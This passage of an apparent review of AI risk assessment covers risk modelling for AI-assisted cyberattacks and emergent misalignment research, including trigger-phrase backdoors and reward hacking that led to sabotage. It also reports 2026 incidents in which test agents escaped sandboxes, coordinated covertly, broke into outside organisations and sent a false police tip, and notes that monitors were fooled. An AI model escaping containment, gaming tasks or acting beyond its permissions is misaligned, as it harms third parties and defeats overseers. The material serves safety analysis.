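The 6.4% is the product of the probabilities of success at nine stages. Five of them are getting in (60%), running the attackers' code (50%), gaining administrator rights (70%), reaching other machines (65%) and locking the data (80%). Together these five bring the chance of success down to 11%, and the other four lower it to 6.4%.

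Some of these inputs are uncertain. The group put the number of gangs at anywhere from 1 to 40. To estimate damage, it compared security companies' figures for the mean ransom payment. One was about $550,000 and another was $3.9 million, a difference partly explained by the different years and sizes of victim they covered. But explicit numbers can be checked in ways that a severity score can't. On these figures, each gang would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransom, or $210,000 per member before costs, which the group thought plausible. The group also falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the check tested only one reviewer.

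The fourth step is to choose evidence about what AI can do. The group used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench uses real software flaws.

Experts then link the benchmarks to the factors. They assume that a particular task is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve and that attackers have full use of the system. They then estimate, for example, the number of gangs. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. The answers form a rough curve from benchmark results to risk, so analysts can update the total when a new system's results come out without consulting the experts again. For each estimate, the experts give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. They make these estimates in two rounds with a discussion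 in between, a variant of the Delphi method.

The last step combines the estimates and their uncertainty using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. Analysts then use the resulting spread of losses to estimate the chance that the yearly loss exceeds a given amount.

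### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

Collecting estimates from human experts is slow. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They assessed only the ransomware scenario, because it alone required 50 estimates from each expert in each round (ten factors at five levels of AI ability). For all nine scenarios, including ransomware for comparison, the group also used five simulated experts. These were copies of the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5, each told to answer as a particular specialist, such as a malware analyst or a threat intelligence analyst.

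AI systems of autumn 2025 raised the estimated loss in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. The estimated loss was higher still if AI could solve every task in both benchmarks. This higher setting probably describes today's strongest systems better, since Astra has taken control of a computer through a well-defended browser. No single factor explained most of the increase across the nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts predicted that more attacks would attract more police attention.

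The estimated loss fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from the ranges they gave, which were narrower than the baseline's and so cut off some of the very high values that pull up an average.

The simulated experts' figures for ransomware against smaller companies show how much care the results need.

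| | Without AI | With AI of autumn 2025: most likely value (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 (4 to 58) |
| Attacks per gang per year | 200 | 215 (71 to 588) |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 6.4% | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) |
| Yearly loss | $102 million | $103 million ($8.8 million to $1.75 billion) |

The two columns are not comparable, so the nearly unchanged loss and much lower chance of success on the right do not show the effect of AI. The left column multiplies best guesses, whereas the last two rows on the right show the most common result of the simulation. With nine uncertain stages, most simulated attacks include at least one stage with a low chance of success, which pulls down the whole product. Multiplying the most likely values with AI, the method used in the left column, gives a chance of success of about 11% and a yearly loss of about $260 million, two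 and a half times the baseline. Depending on the method, the same estimates can therefore lead to the conclusion that AI hardly changed the loss or that it more than doubled it.

The human experts predicted a larger increase in total loss than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The two groups gave similar estimates for the stages of an attack, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower. Both groups made mistakes. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less risk from a more capable AI system, although they had been told that it could do everything the weaker one could. One human expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently having ignored it.

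For eight of the nine scenarios, the estimates of AI's effect come from a single AI model playing five roles, with one human expert checking for implausible values. Jackson and colleagues consider it circular to ask AI to estimate the dangers of AI, a problem that could get worse if systems learn to recognise when someone is assessing them. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions but think they can help to set priorities. Even that use seems hard to justify for the eight scenarios without a human panel, and the work is more convincing as a demonstration of the method.

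### Modelling the attacker's costs

An analyst can also estimate how much AI reduces the resources an attack requires. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) assembled a set of representative attacks from more than 12,000 real cases that involved AI. They used the security company Mandiant's records of past break-ins and expert estimates of historical attacks to compare the resources that each stage of an attack requires. They call a stage a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the attack's total resources, and they measure how much AI reduces the resources needed for each bottleneck.

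The fraud gang described earlier spent 20 hours per victim on writing (83% of the total) and 4 hours on collecting the money (17%). Both stages are therefore bottlenecks, but a developer with time to test for only one of these abilities should choose writing.

The 10% line can mislead when an attack has many small stages. If eleven stages cost the same, each accounts for about 9% of the total, so none counts as a bottleneck. But AI that halved the cost of every stage would still halve the cost of the attack.

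A cost model also doesn't estimate harm. It shows that AI could save the gang 20 hours of writing per victim, but not whether the gang would use that time to rob more people, choose richer victims or work less. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities for a different reason, which is that measuring cost forces analysts to convert time, money and knowledge into one unit. They accept that costs give a simpler idea of uplift, and they use costs elsewhere in their method to help estimate how many attacks each group would attempt.

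### Working from capabilities and from harms

Both of these methods start with attacks that somebody has already chosen, so any attack left out adds nothing to the total. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) puts much more effort into finding possible harms. It divides an AI system into "aspects" of four kinds: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances, and the parts of society that it could affect. For each aspect, the assessor asks whether it could be a bottleneck for some harm and how it combines with other aspects. The assessor also considers harm from incompetence as well as competence. For example, a coding agent could help a hostile customer because it is good at finding software flaws, or leave a dangerous flaw open because it is bad at judging which ones matter.

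The assessor then traces risk pathways in both directions. The forward search starts from the agent's access to email, through which a planted instruction could lead to a leaked password and then to an intruder in the customer's network. The backward search starts from a hospital whose booking system has stopped. A faulty update, a deleted database or an intruder with a password could have caused the failure. Both searches reach the password, which completes one pathway. Only the backward search finds the faulty update, because the update has nothing to do with email. Murray and colleagues call this approach systematic but warn that it could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

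Wisakanto and colleagues estimate likelihood by multiplying the probabilities that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if they do. Suppose these are 90%, 5% and 10% for the hospital. The result is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0045, or about 1 in 220. The assessor reports only the broad band containing this figure, for example from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The result would stay in that band even if the true chance of misuse were half or twice the estimate. The assessor then combines the likelihood band with a severity band to get one of ten risk levels, and records the assumptions and uncertainties behind it.

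Using bands is a sensible compromise when the inputs are guesses, but it shares a weakness with the risk matrix: two hazards in the same band can differ in likelihood by a factor of ten. A vendor could use the bands to sort its sixty hazards, then build a full calculation for only the top few. It would struggle to do more, because a single model in the style of Murray and colleagues can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

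### How far to trust the totals

Jackson and colleagues collected objections to this kind of work at a workshop with 22 experts. Their group includes Malcolm Murray, who led the cyberattack study, so they are not hostile critics.

The most common objection is false precision. In the ransomware scenario, the top of the range for the yearly loss is about 200 times the bottom. Jackson and colleagues report doubts about whether extra detail helps when data are sparse, because it can make a result look accurate while adding assumptions that nobody can check. They reply that an order of priority can be right even when the totals are wrong. Two risk models might give very different estimates of the yearly damage and still rank the same safeguard as the most helpful.

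Calculation is better at choosing between safeguards than at ranking different hazards, which is what the vendor originally wanted. In the fraud model, a safeguard that halves the success rate prevents more loss than one that cuts the number of campaigns by a fifth, whether there are 50 groups or 5,000, because the unknown number of groups multiplies both results equally. This works only for safeguards against the same hazard. If fraud could cost the vendor's customers from $1 million to $200 million, and stolen code from $2 million to $150 million, these ranges don't show which hazard should rank first.

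Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several models of the same hazard on different assumptions, as climate scientists do. Analysts can be more confident in results that agree, and can learn from the differences which assumption matters. Agreement is weak evidence if all the models share a mistake, and Murray and colleagues admit that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

The link from benchmarks to attacks is harder to defend. The best AI system for which the group had detailed BountyBench results had solved five of the 47 tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. To fit this into its method, the group added up the ranks to get 113 and treated the system as able to solve only the 14 easiest tasks, whose ranks add up to 105. To estimate the chance that a victim pays the ransom, the group used Cybench because it includes tasks about encryption. The group conceded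 that neither benchmark suited this estimate, and several of the human experts found it hard to infer anything about negotiation from a coding test.

Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks because they are cheap and apply to many AI systems, including future ones. Trials that compare people with and without AI would be more informative, but they are expensive and soon out of date. These are good practical reasons, but they don't strengthen the link. All of AI's estimated effect enters the calculation through this link, so a careful baseline and 100,000 simulated results can't correct a bad guess about it.

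Attackers and defenders also change what they do. Murray and colleagues cite figures showing that the average payout to criminals using LockBit, a ransomware service, fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to about $5,000 in 2025, after police disrupted it. Their calculations leave out new defences that companies might adopt and assume that attackers can get around an AI system's safeguards completely. Both choices push the estimates up. But the nine scenarios cover only part of all cybercrime, and the method probably underestimates rare, enormous losses. These gaps push the estimates down, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

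Analysts could include each side's reactions in the calculation, but every reaction needs more estimates. The workshop's participants generally favoured updating a risk model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or the discovery of a new kind of attack. To make that possible, analysts would list every assumption with the evidence for it. The coding agent's vendor could do this in its risk register, where the entry "the filter misses 10% of planted emails" would have a date, a source and a note to retest it whenever the vendor changes the AI model.

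The calculations are least useful for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that such an event would have no precedent. The first estimates therefore have to come almost entirely from experts. There is also no baseline without AI for comparison, and no equivalent of the ATT&CK catalogue to supply the stages. Murray and colleagues believe their method can still work, because such an event would also have an actor, a series of steps and a measurable harm. Breaking the event into steps would at least show where experts disagree.

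But the evidence about AI's abilities may be unreliable in this case. A system that deliberately did badly in tests would lower the estimates in every scenario, and Murray and colleagues expect the chance that tests understate AI's abilities to matter more than any other number in the calculation. If experts put the chance of losing control of an AI system at 1 in 1,000, but also see a 1 in 20 chance that the system hid its abilities during testing, the first estimate is of little use until someone has addressed that possibility.

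## Can failures without precedent be identified in advance?

Neither expert judgement nor calculation can rank a hazard that is missing from the risk register. People disagree about how complete a register can be before anyone has run the system.

Safety engineers tend to think that systematic analysis can find most serious hazards in advance, and some security specialists agree. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, argues that when AI models got out of their test environments in 2026, the problem was mainly containment, which the security fundamentals of the past three decades already cover. Others think that emergent failures can be found only by running a system and watching it, because nobody can tell from a model's design what it has learned in training. *Declare and Justify* comes close to this view, concluding that developers of autonomous AI systems cannot justify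 assuming that analysts have considered every threat.

Documents written before a failure are the best evidence on this question, because hindsight could not have shaped them. But almost every list of AI risks has an entry such as "the system acts against its developer's wishes", which would cover nearly any emergent failure. An entry is useful only if it is specific enough to suggest a safeguard that would have prevented the harm.

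### Harmful behaviour from training on insecure code

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on about 6,000 exchanges in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on that work, the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. On a set of open questions unrelated to code, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some of the misaligned answers recommended that AI enslave humanity.

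Two controls narrowed down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, so training on code was not enough to cause the effect. Models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes, such as a computer security class, did not change either, so the flaws alone can't explain it. The effect seems to depend on whether the assistant in the examples is helping the user or quietly harming them.

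The problem can also be hidden. In another version of the experiment, the assistant in the examples wrote insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model misbehaved when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have missed the misbehavior.

One proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including malicious ones. Training it further on examples of an assistant that secretly sabotages its user would then make the malicious character more likely in every conversation. OpenAI researchers later found some support for this in GPT-4o, where a pattern of internal activity linked to villainous characters became stronger after such training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes narrow fine-tuning as eroding a model's earlier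 safety training. Erosion alone doesn't explain why the educational examples did so little damage. But both explanations could be partly right, since safety training may work by making the malicious character less likely.

Later work found the effect in more realistic training. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic paper from November 2025 on reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Anthropic's researchers gave an experimental model information about ways to cheat and trained it on real coding environments used to develop Claude. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. Telling the model during training that the shortcuts were acceptable largely prevented this, which fits the result with educational code.

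Betley and colleagues had not expected their results, and they checked whether others would have. Before publishing, they showed researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising. Their answers are better evidence than answers collected after publication, when many people would say they had expected the results.

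None of the four starting points would have helped much. Suppose the coding agent's vendor had planned to fine-tune its model on customers' old code. A HAZOP team would probably have noted only that flawed examples could teach the agent to write flawed code. An analyst who started from the adversary might have thought of someone poisoning the training data, but mainly as a way to plant flaws. Capability tests would have shown no dangerous new ability. The record would have helped most, because Qi and colleagues had already shown that fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals. But a vendor that retested refusals could still have missed the problem, since the models trained on insecure code continued to refuse most harmful requests.

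Researchers found emergent misalignment by running a system, but they did so in a laboratory, before it was known to have hurt anyone. Running a system and watching for failures therefore doesn't have to mean waiting for customers to come to harm.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident."

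The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it without its products' safeguards to measure the most the models could do. The test environment had no direct internet access, but it could reach an internal store of software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used this store to exchange messages and eventually to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and looked for them there.

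| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, they began leaving notes for one another in the package store | No response recorded |
| 26 May | They reached the internet through the store | Around this time, an internal team saw the messages and some of the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | During an ExploitGym run, they gained administrator control of the store | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
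| 4–7 July | Their heavy activity made the store unavailable | Responders found the takeover, rebuilt the store and resumed cyber evaluations |
| 8–13 July | They found another way out and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the break-in |
| 16–21 July | Some agents attacked OpenAI's own systems | After Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July and OpenAI received an alert on 19 July, OpenAI connected the two on 20 July and went public the next day |

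The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

OpenAI found several causes. One was that some tasks may have been impossible, as the test's creators had warned. In OpenAI's trials, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one that some model had solved ((0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47).

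The models had also learned to look for ways around obstacles. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. It gained access to the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had become more common during training runs that contributed to the main model. The model's persistence made this worse, since agents that worked on a task for longer were more likely to join the message board.

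OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that resulted from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", but the details make it look less like bad luck. Impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages between agents tend to occur together, because a persistent agent with an impossible task has good reason to look for help. After OpenAI rebuilt the package store on 6 July, agents had a new message board within three days.

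OpenAI has since cut or narrowed its research systems' internet access and added separate layers of isolation around high-risk work. It has also extended automated monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions to training and evaluation. The monitoring is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI now plans to test the alignment of research models as well as released ones, and to set clearer rules about who can stop a run.

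OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it improved its detection after it knew what to look for, so the estimate doesn't show how well the monitoring would catch a different failure. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. The on-call staff received one on 27 June, two weeks before agents first ran commands at Hugging Face.

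### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check whether Claude had done something similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The search began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests had left the connection open. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

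In August Anthropic discovered that its search had missed some transcripts, and it found a fourth incident, from January, among them. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported on 9 September that the wider search had found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

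Anthropic also changed its mind about what had gone wrong. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards this belief, and that some of its behaviour was reckless. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. When Anthropic reran parts of it with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. People can therefore see a failure and still misjudge its cause, at least at first.

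The October review covered less serious behaviour. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, explains that Anthropic first extended its search beyond cybersecurity tests to other runs with possible internet access. It looked for incidents as severe as the earlier ones and found none, and only then looked for milder cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, puts what it found into four categories:

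- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, which belonged to a university.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It got around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

The form was a Philadelphia police page for tips about unsolved murders, and the tip was invented. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, dates the tip to 18 July. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The tip does not seem to have diverted any officers, but if it had, nobody at Anthropic could have warned them in time.

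Anthropic considers the impact of these cases minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the four earlier incidents. That seems fair for the cases it describes. It is harder to judge how common they are because, as Rijo points out, Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. It was still searching a much larger set of transcripts when it published the review. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is sure that its new monitoring works.

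### What earlier documents had listed

People had already identified most of the factors that combined in these incidents. OpenAI had written about reward hacking a decade earlier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which describes tests of two Claude models released in May 2025, includes evaluations of reward hacking and of how safely the models act as agents.

The record also contained something close to a precedent. In April 2026 the AI Incident Database added a case in which Anthropic told an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to get out of a secured test environment and contact a researcher. The model did so, then posted details of its method on several public websites, apparently without being asked. Anyone who read that entry could have known three months ahead that a model could get past such a boundary and then do more than its instructions required.

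These documents also show how people ranked the hazard. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in less than 0.01% of outputs. Even a rate that low can mean many cases when use is heavy. If a company's agents produced a million outputs a day, a rate just under 0.01% would mean almost 100 cases a day. Upstox's *Claude AI model showed signs of covert sabotage* (February 2026) reported that Anthropic had also seen Claude Opus 4.6 take unauthorised actions, such as sending emails.

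In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". The incidents of 2026 do not show that this rating was wrong, because it covered models deployed by summer 2025 and none of the incidents was a catastrophe. But a low rating for catastrophe can easily make a hazard seem unimportant, and a break-in at another company is a serious harm even if nobody dies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework carried a similar risk of making hazards seem unimportant, because it left most emergent failures in its Research Categories.

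The setting of the incidents was easier to overlook than the behaviour. Feakins and colleagues, who had criticised safety cases based on tests of a finished model, also noted before the July disclosures that other researchers had left open how far current training encourages deceptive behaviour. The incidents at both companies happened during development and testing, with the usual safeguards switched off, so a safety case for the finished product would have covered neither the research model at OpenAI nor the misconfigured tests at Anthropic.

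Two of the four starting points, the model and the record, had led analysts to identify unauthorised action by agents. Starting from the system should have worked too. An STPA analyst who drew the test environment would have had to include the package store and ask what might happen if an agent used it for something else. Starting from the adversary would have helped only if the analysts had treated the model itself as an adversary, as Shah and colleagues recommend. OpenAI had clearly considered part of this, since it built the environment to prevent uncontrolled internet access, but it based the strength of the controls on its understanding of the threat at the time.

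The message board is more plausibly a new kind of failure. OpenAI calls the coordination unexpected, and its agents were working on separate tasks without the collaboration tool it provides. Some lists included risks from interacting AI agents, but only as a broad topic that few documents discussed, and it would have been hard to predict from this that agents would leave notes in a package store. Even so, the hazard was unidentified only until May, when OpenAI's staff saw it happening. For the next six weeks, the problem was that incident responders did not realise how much it mattered.

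These failures look easier to predict in hindsight than they were. Chan, in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, quotes an expert who thought that nobody should be surprised when an AI system with a goal meets it in unintended ways. That is reasonable, but the expert was speaking after the event, and an engineer could not have used the remark to decide which connection to close. By the stricter test of whether a warning points to the right safeguard, a general warning about reward hacking did not predict the break-in, but the worry about uncontrolled internet access passes. The false police tip was partly foreseeable. An analyst could have listed "the agent submits a form without permission" as a hazard, which would have suggested blocking such submissions, even if nobody would have thought of an unsolved murder.

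### Searching for hazards that nobody has listed

Automated audits are the most direct attempt to find unlisted failures. The appendices to Anthropic's full sabotage report (2025) contain the materials for one. An auditor model probes the model under test using seed instructions that describe situations to explore, and a judge model then assesses the transcripts and writes a summary. The auditor can follow up on anything odd, but the system depends on what people have told it to look for, as does Perez and colleagues' automated red team.

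Researchers have found specific failures by working with detailed scenarios. In a set of case studies, Anthropic describes agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a human to act for them. The purpose was to turn abstract threats into behaviour that developers can measure. The coding agent's vendor could use the case of the hidden code change almost unchanged, by checking whether the agent's summaries for the developer leave anything out.

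Anthropic had no warning from audits before the incidents in its cybersecurity tests. It had never run a test in which the task could not be solved within the set limits and there was mixed evidence about whether the environment was real. When it built one, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved similarly in about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about how well simulation results carry over to the real world.

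These figures suggest that choosing the right conditions matters much more than the number of runs. The three incidents from July involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. A tester who picked 1,000 of those runs at random would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six. In the replica, Mythos 5 failed 80% of the time, so two runs would have had a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of revealing the problem. Outsiders may be more likely to find the right conditions because they set up their tests differently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on, the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

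Supporters of systematic search can use what the other side has learned. A team can't list everything a model might do, but it can list ways a task or its surroundings might go wrong, then run the model in each condition to see how it reacts instead of guessing. The vendor could give the coding agent a bug that can't be fixed or a test that contradicts the specification, or leave a password where the agent will find it. HAZOP guidewords would produce many such conditions.

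Monitoring looks for failures in ordinary work as well as in tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August, describes a classifier that watches for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also ran monitors over recent transcripts and found several badly configured environments that models had exploited without compromising any outside system. But a monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the worst of the incidents, because Mythos 5's argument that it was in a simulation persuaded the monitor as well.

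Staged release means giving a system to a few users first, then to more as evidence builds up. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic have released models first to selected partners. Staged release is a sensible way to limit the damage from an unlisted hazard, because a failure at ten companies is easier to reverse than one at ten thousand. The incidents of 2026 came from training, testing and internal use, so they provide little evidence about how well staged release finds such hazards, but they do show that a developer also needs stages before release. The coding agent's vendor might let a new version work on dummy code, then on the vendor's own code, and then on a customer's. The early users also have to differ from one another, or they will all miss the same things.

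There is much better evidence for sharing reports of incidents and near misses. OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, and within three days Anthropic had found three break-ins that neither it nor the victims it could reach had noticed. While preparing transcripts for METR's independent review of those break-ins, Anthropic came across the records that contained the fourth. Its continuing search then led to the milder cases in October. OpenAI's report thus led to the discovery of failures at Anthropic that months of testing had not revealed, because people now knew what to look for.

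The same sequence suggests that late reporting can delay the discovery of other incidents. OpenAI's staff saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet around 26 May, before the break-in at Hugging Face. If OpenAI had shared that near miss, Anthropic might have searched its records eight weeks earlier, when they already contained the incident from January and at least one from April.

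## Does measured capability predict harm from misuse?

Hazards from misuse, such as AI-assisted hacking, are mostly easier to name than emergent failures. But people disagree about whether a model's test results predict how much harm people will do with it.

Developers mostly act as if measured capability predicts harm from misuse. They tie safeguards to capability thresholds, even though those safeguards also limit legitimate use. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that Claude Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, so it sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, Opus 5. The company acknowledges that this makes Fable unusable for professional biology research for now. The argument for such caution is that developers can test a model before release but can observe harm only afterwards.

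Critics reply that harm also depends on who wants to cause it, whether they can get the model, whether its safeguards stop them, and how hard the remaining steps are. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that people working alone mainly gain information and troubleshooting help from AI, while their lack of expertise and the physical work still hold them back. Developers partly agree. After testing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that the real-world risk from measured uplift depends on factors "that remain difficult to quantify". Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI system than with other available means.

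A hypothetical example shows why the hard steps matter. Suppose 1,000 people want to make a dangerous substance. Without AI, 100 of them can write a workable plan, and 5 of those can carry it out. A model then gives all 1,000 a workable plan. If practical skill is just as common among the other 900, 50 people will now succeed. If none of the other 900 have that skill, the number stays at 5. A test of planning alone can't distinguish a tenfold increase in successes from no increase.

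### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

AI helps novices a lot with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use leading models of mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others had only the internet. Those with AI were reportedly 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The reported figure is probably an odds ratio, because the largest gain on any single set was about fourfold. If so, a novice who would get 10% of the answers right without AI would get about 32% right with it. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often scored higher alone than novices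 did with them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities.

The trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the most important so far because it took place in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human help on tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks.

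o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). A model can therefore beat most experts in a written test without noticeably increasing the number of novices who finish the work.

However, the trial does not show that AI was useless. Fewer people finished than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts of 12% and 27% from a survey of 30 people with excellent forecasting records and 47 experts in biosecurity or virology. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical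 task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 (some hindrance) to 2.62 (considerable help). The AI group also had more people reach 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

If the models helped so little because novices lacked manual skill, a better chatbot won't change much. Participants in both groups called YouTube their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. Models from 2026 gave the correct advice, so part of the barrier has probably gone, and the 2025 result is a poor guide to what novices could do with today's models. Only another laboratory trial can show how much of the barrier remains.

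*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an unreleased model in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group used a search engine, another used the model, and a third planned without the model and then revised the plan with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and worth at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

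Only the radiological plans met that standard. Yet the graders rated the model's instruction as expert-level about as often for chemical weapons (69%) as for radiological ones (68%). Someone who looked only at the quality of the model's output would have ranked the two hazards equally. The standard is strict, so the model may still have helped with the plans that failed it. Nobody carried out any of the plans. After Amazon, the developer, added safeguards for the radiological hazard, the model fell below the thresholds in a repeat test.

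Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of a newer model that used a different comparison. The trial tested whether Beam helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, which was already available. It was small and its result was not statistically significant, so it provides very little evidence. It also didn't measure how much either model helps compared with a search engine.

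### People who already have some expertise

Most of these participants were novices, but people with training may be more dangerous. Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training, but no weapons background, to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 on average and did significantly better than six who had only the internet. None of them produced a complete protocol. Biologists with the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, while those with Opus 4.5, which is older still, averaged 5.6. The better result with the oldest model may reflect how much results vary in groups this small, although the Opus 4.5 group also had an extra day.

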